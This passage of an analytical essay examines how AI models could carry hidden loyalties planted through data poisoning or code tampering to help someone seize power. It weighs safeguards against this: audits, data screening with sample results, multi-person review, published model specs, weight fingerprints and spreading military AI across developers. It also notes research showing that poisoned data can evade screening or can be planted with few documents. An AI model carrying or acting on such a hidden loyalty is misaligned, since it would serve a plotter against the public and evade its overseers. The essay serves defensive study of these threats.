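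An auditor could test every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation. Testing 200 names in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of search too expensive, but a large developer might succeed with it if the list included the actual beneficiary.

Screening the training data worked better. The researchers asked another AI model to rate 100 conversations from each of several training sets for how worrying they were.

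| Share of training data that was tampered with | Expected number in a sample of 100 | Conversations given the top rating | Of those, actually tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

This is encouraging, because one real discovery could be enough to start an investigation. But the samples are tiny, and the conversations openly encouraged violence, which made them easier to spot. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created tampered data that survived 11 kinds of screening and treatment, including having another model reword every example. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that tampered data with little effect on its own can become effective when a developer mixes it with clean data, so testing a suspicious batch separately may be misleading. Screening can therefore catch crude tampering, but a clean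 result is weak evidence that a skilled attacker hasn't tampered with the data.

Auditors may do better if they can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Davidson and colleagues cite an exercise by Samuel Marks and others in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only talk to the model did not.

Nobody has publicly shown that a developer planted a hidden loyalty in a widely used model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one leading model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outsiders noticed this behavior, but it does not prove that anyone intended it, and a competent plotter would try to make a hidden loyalty harder to notice.

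### What each remedy leaves to trust

Davidson and colleagues want several people to review all the code that goes into making a model, and separate teams to control different stages of the work. They acknowledge that two people might conspire to write and approve malicious code. It also matters who picks the reviewers. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 engineers would help the chief executive plant a hidden loyalty in a model. If the company draws three reviewers at random, the chance that all three are willing to help is less than one in a thousand, but if the chief executive chooses them, it may be close to certain that they all are. Review by three copies of the same AI adds little protection over review by one. Outsiders have to trust that at least one reviewer is honest and skilled enough to spot the problem.

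Publishing a model spec, a statement of how a model should behave, works best against loyalties that a leader demands openly. If a spec required military AI to put the president above the law, people could read it and object. Davidson and colleagues want specs to require models to obey the law and also to refuse to help plant hidden loyalties, because planting one might not be illegal. In a constitutional crisis, though, officials may disagree about what the law is. Outsiders also have to trust the developer to train the model on its published rules and to control any versions without safeguards that its researchers use.

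Tamper-evident records could expose some secret changes. A developer can take a fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and store copies in several places, so that any later change to the weights produces a mismatch. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends also keeping a tamper-evident record of all the training data. Its author suspects that AI companies currently audit the finished model but can't reliably stop somebody from replacing it afterwards. If so, a plotter would not need to tamper with the training data.

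Like Yudkowsky's flight recorder, such a record helps only if it is complete, so outsiders have to trust the people who decide what goes into it. Even a complete record may include tampering that nobody can yet recognise. Investigators could search it again once they had better methods, which is a good reason to start keeping one early.

Independent examination before launch is an older idea. In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, one commenter trusted Yudkowsky's intentions but would not have let the Singularity Institute switch on an AI on his word alone. Another thought a selfish builder would gain little from making an AI favour its creator, and would risk being discovered or introducing an extra bug. That commenter still saw a serious risk of mistakes and thought only close examination by many qualified people could reduce it, but judged secrecy safer on balance. A third wanted to examine the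 AI while the Institute was building it, arguing that this would be faster and more thorough than pausing a finished project, and would save more lives.

Inspectors are also more likely to find a hidden loyalty if they examine the work as it proceeds, because they can see the code and data before anyone can remove the evidence. But they would probably need AI to read so much material, and if they used the developer's own model they would be in the position of Thompson's suspicious programmer. They could borrow Wheeler's idea and use a rival company's model, chosen after training had finished. The two models might still share a fault, because companies train on much of the same public text. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of very different sizes. Outsiders would have to trust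 that the examiners were honest, that the same attacker had not reached both companies, and that the developer launched the model they had examined.

Dispersing power limits what a hidden loyalty can achieve. Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to buy AI from several developers, and no single person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Models from different companies could monitor one another, provided the companies had not all built them with the same AI. The public would have to trust the holders of power not to join forces, and trust each of them not to do something terrible with its own share. Sharing an AI that can break into computers makes a coup harder but gives more people a chance to misuse it. Davidson and colleagues would therefore give the most dangerous abilities to a limited number of auditors, officials and legislators instead of the public.

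Banerjee and Aarne also recommend layers of protection, including access controls, tamper-proof logs and monitoring of a model in use, so that an attacker would have to defeat several of them. They consider every layer seriously underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will get the work funded.

### Who pays for the controls, and who holds them

Developers can reply that checking slows down careful companies while careless ones race ahead. The delay could be large. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Claude's working sessions consist of "around 80% idly waiting for human input". If people answered instantly, the same work could finish in about a fifth of the time, so a company that insists on human approval gives up a lot of speed. This is a good reason to apply the slowest controls to every leading developer at once, but a poor reason to reject controls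 that hardly delay anybody, such as storing a fingerprint of a model's weights. A leader also has less of an excuse to remove controls that cause little delay.

A more troubling reply is that controls on builders give power to the controllers. Government officials may want to seize power too, and an inspector who can block a launch might demand favours in return for approval. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, begin with James Madison's warning that a government must be able to control the governed and be made to control itself. They describe ThinThread, a surveillance system that William Binney started at the US National Security Agency. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link the target to a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without those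 protections eventually replaced it.

Peterson and colleagues would prefer "a mutually-watching system of watchers", with an open design and no central authority. The system would reveal information to people only when someone crossed a line everyone had agreed on in advance, and it would act against any watcher that malfunctioned. But they also want it to maintain "an effective monopoly of force", so the public would have to trust whoever wrote the system's rules, as with Yudkowsky's Sysop.

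It is safer to let several bodies inspect a developer's records, and perhaps block a launch, than to let any one of them give the AI orders. For that reason Davidson and colleagues oppose merging AI development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. A single project might reduce racing and improve security, but it would leave no rival able to check its models.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because some leaders would consider seizing power only if it were easy, and because other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Cancelling an audit or dismissing the reviewers could also alert people who had trusted the leader. But this warning helps only if people can still act on it, so the safeguards need to be working before AI replaces the soldiers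 and employees who might refuse an order.
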